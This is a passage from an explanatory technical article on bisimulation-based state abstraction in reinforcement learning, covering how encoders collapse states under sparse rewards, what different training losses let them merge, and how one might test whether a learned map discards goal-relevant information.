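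In a sparser version of CartPole, the agent earned a reward only when the pole was within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC's abstract states exploded in size and it failed the task. Limiting their length improved performance at once. When irrelevant random numbers were added to the observations, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without a bisimulation metric, also failed, but combining limited length with the exploration reward still succeeded. In a task where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the scores of every method without the exploration reward stayed near zero, and DBC with that reward alone was unstable. Inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier once the other two remedies were in place.

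The researchers could notice these failures either from returns that stayed low or from abstract states with abnormal sizes or distances. Both checks detect damage to the task that the agent is training on, so a map that merges only states this task does not need to distinguish would pass them.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) deals with the same collapse by comparing predicted rewards instead of observed ones, with a network that models the predictions as Gaussian distributions. It proves that the distances then don't all vanish when rewards are sparse. But a positive distance can be uninformative, since two independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ differ by about 1.13σ on average, even if they come from identical states.

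DHPG's map losses have the same weakness. While every stored reward is zero, an encoder that sends all states to one point makes the transition, reward and distance losses all zero. The critic for the original process can still learn once a reward arrives, which may be one reason harder tasks need that critic.

### Using an encoder for a different reward

The training loss determines which states the learned map can merge without penalty. The table uses the three-cell corridor with the randomly coloured lamp, where the first task rewards the agent equally at either end. Its entries follow from the losses, not from an experiment.

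| What the encoder learns to predict | What it can merge without penalty |
|---|---|
| Next abstract state only | Everything |
| Next abstract state and one reward (either end) | The two ends, and the lamp's colours |
| Next abstract state and two separate rewards (left end, right end) | The lamp's colours |
| The action between two successive states | The lamp's colours |
| Next abstract state, with contrastive comparisons | Nothing that the comparisons cover |

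Training on several rewards preserves the information needed for goals similar to the ones in training, but it allows the encoder to merge the lamp's colours unless one of the rewards depends on them. Inverse dynamics also allows this, because it keeps only what the agent can control. Contrastive comparisons preserve the information needed for the widest range of goals, but in this corridor they conflict with the transition loss, which is lower when the encoder ignores the unpredictable colour.

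Some encoders instead learn to reconstruct the whole image. In principle they preserve everything in the image, but a small object affects few pixels, so they may use their capacity for features that matter less to a goal.

A second task from van der Pol and colleagues, set in a room with a key and an envelope, comes closest to testing lost goals. The agent trained to deliver the key, but at test time it had to deliver either the key or the envelope, chosen at random. The table again shows average steps, up to 100.

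| Method | Training goals | Test goals |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that takes the goal as an input, with no model | 10.1 | 38.3 |
| Reconstruct images first, then learn transitions | 29.6 | 22.5 |
| Reconstruct images and learn transitions together | 60.3 | 52.7 |
| Transition and reward losses only | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| The same losses with one comparison state | 8.5 | 8.4 |

The contrastive map worked well for the new goals. If the agent had failed every time it was asked for the envelope, it would have averaged about 54 steps. The policy without a model did much worse on the test goals, even though the researchers had dropped the runs in which it failed to learn the training goals.

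The result does not show that an encoder can recover a goal that was absent from its training reward. During training, the agent received a penalty of 1 for picking up the wrong object, so the reward already distinguished between the key and the envelope. The contrastive comparisons also separated states that differed only in the envelope's position or presence. The version without the reward loss ran only in the single-object room, so the effect of training on dynamics alone is unknown for this task.

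Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tested reuse more directly by changing the reward. After 500,000 steps, they moved the actor, the critics and the map to another task with the same body. They report that DHPG transferred as well as the other methods. This is good evidence that the map does not impair later learning. It is only weak evidence that the map kept the information the second task needed, because if training continues after the switch, learning from the new reward can separate states that were merged under the old one, and the learning curve would show at most a delay.

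None of these experiments measures the loss of a goal directly. One way to do so would be to train an encoder on one reward, freeze it, and then choose a second reward that differs between states that are equivalent under the first. One agent would learn the second task from the frozen abstract states and another from the original observations. If both had enough training, a lasting gap between their scores would show what the encoder had discarded. In the corridor, the first task could reward either end and the second only the left. If the encoder had merged the two ends, the agent using abstract states would be unable to tell which end it had reached, while the agent using the original observations could learn to go left every time.

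The second reward determines what such a test can find, and a tester who never thinks of the lamp will not choose a reward that depends on its colour. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing apparently irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not met.
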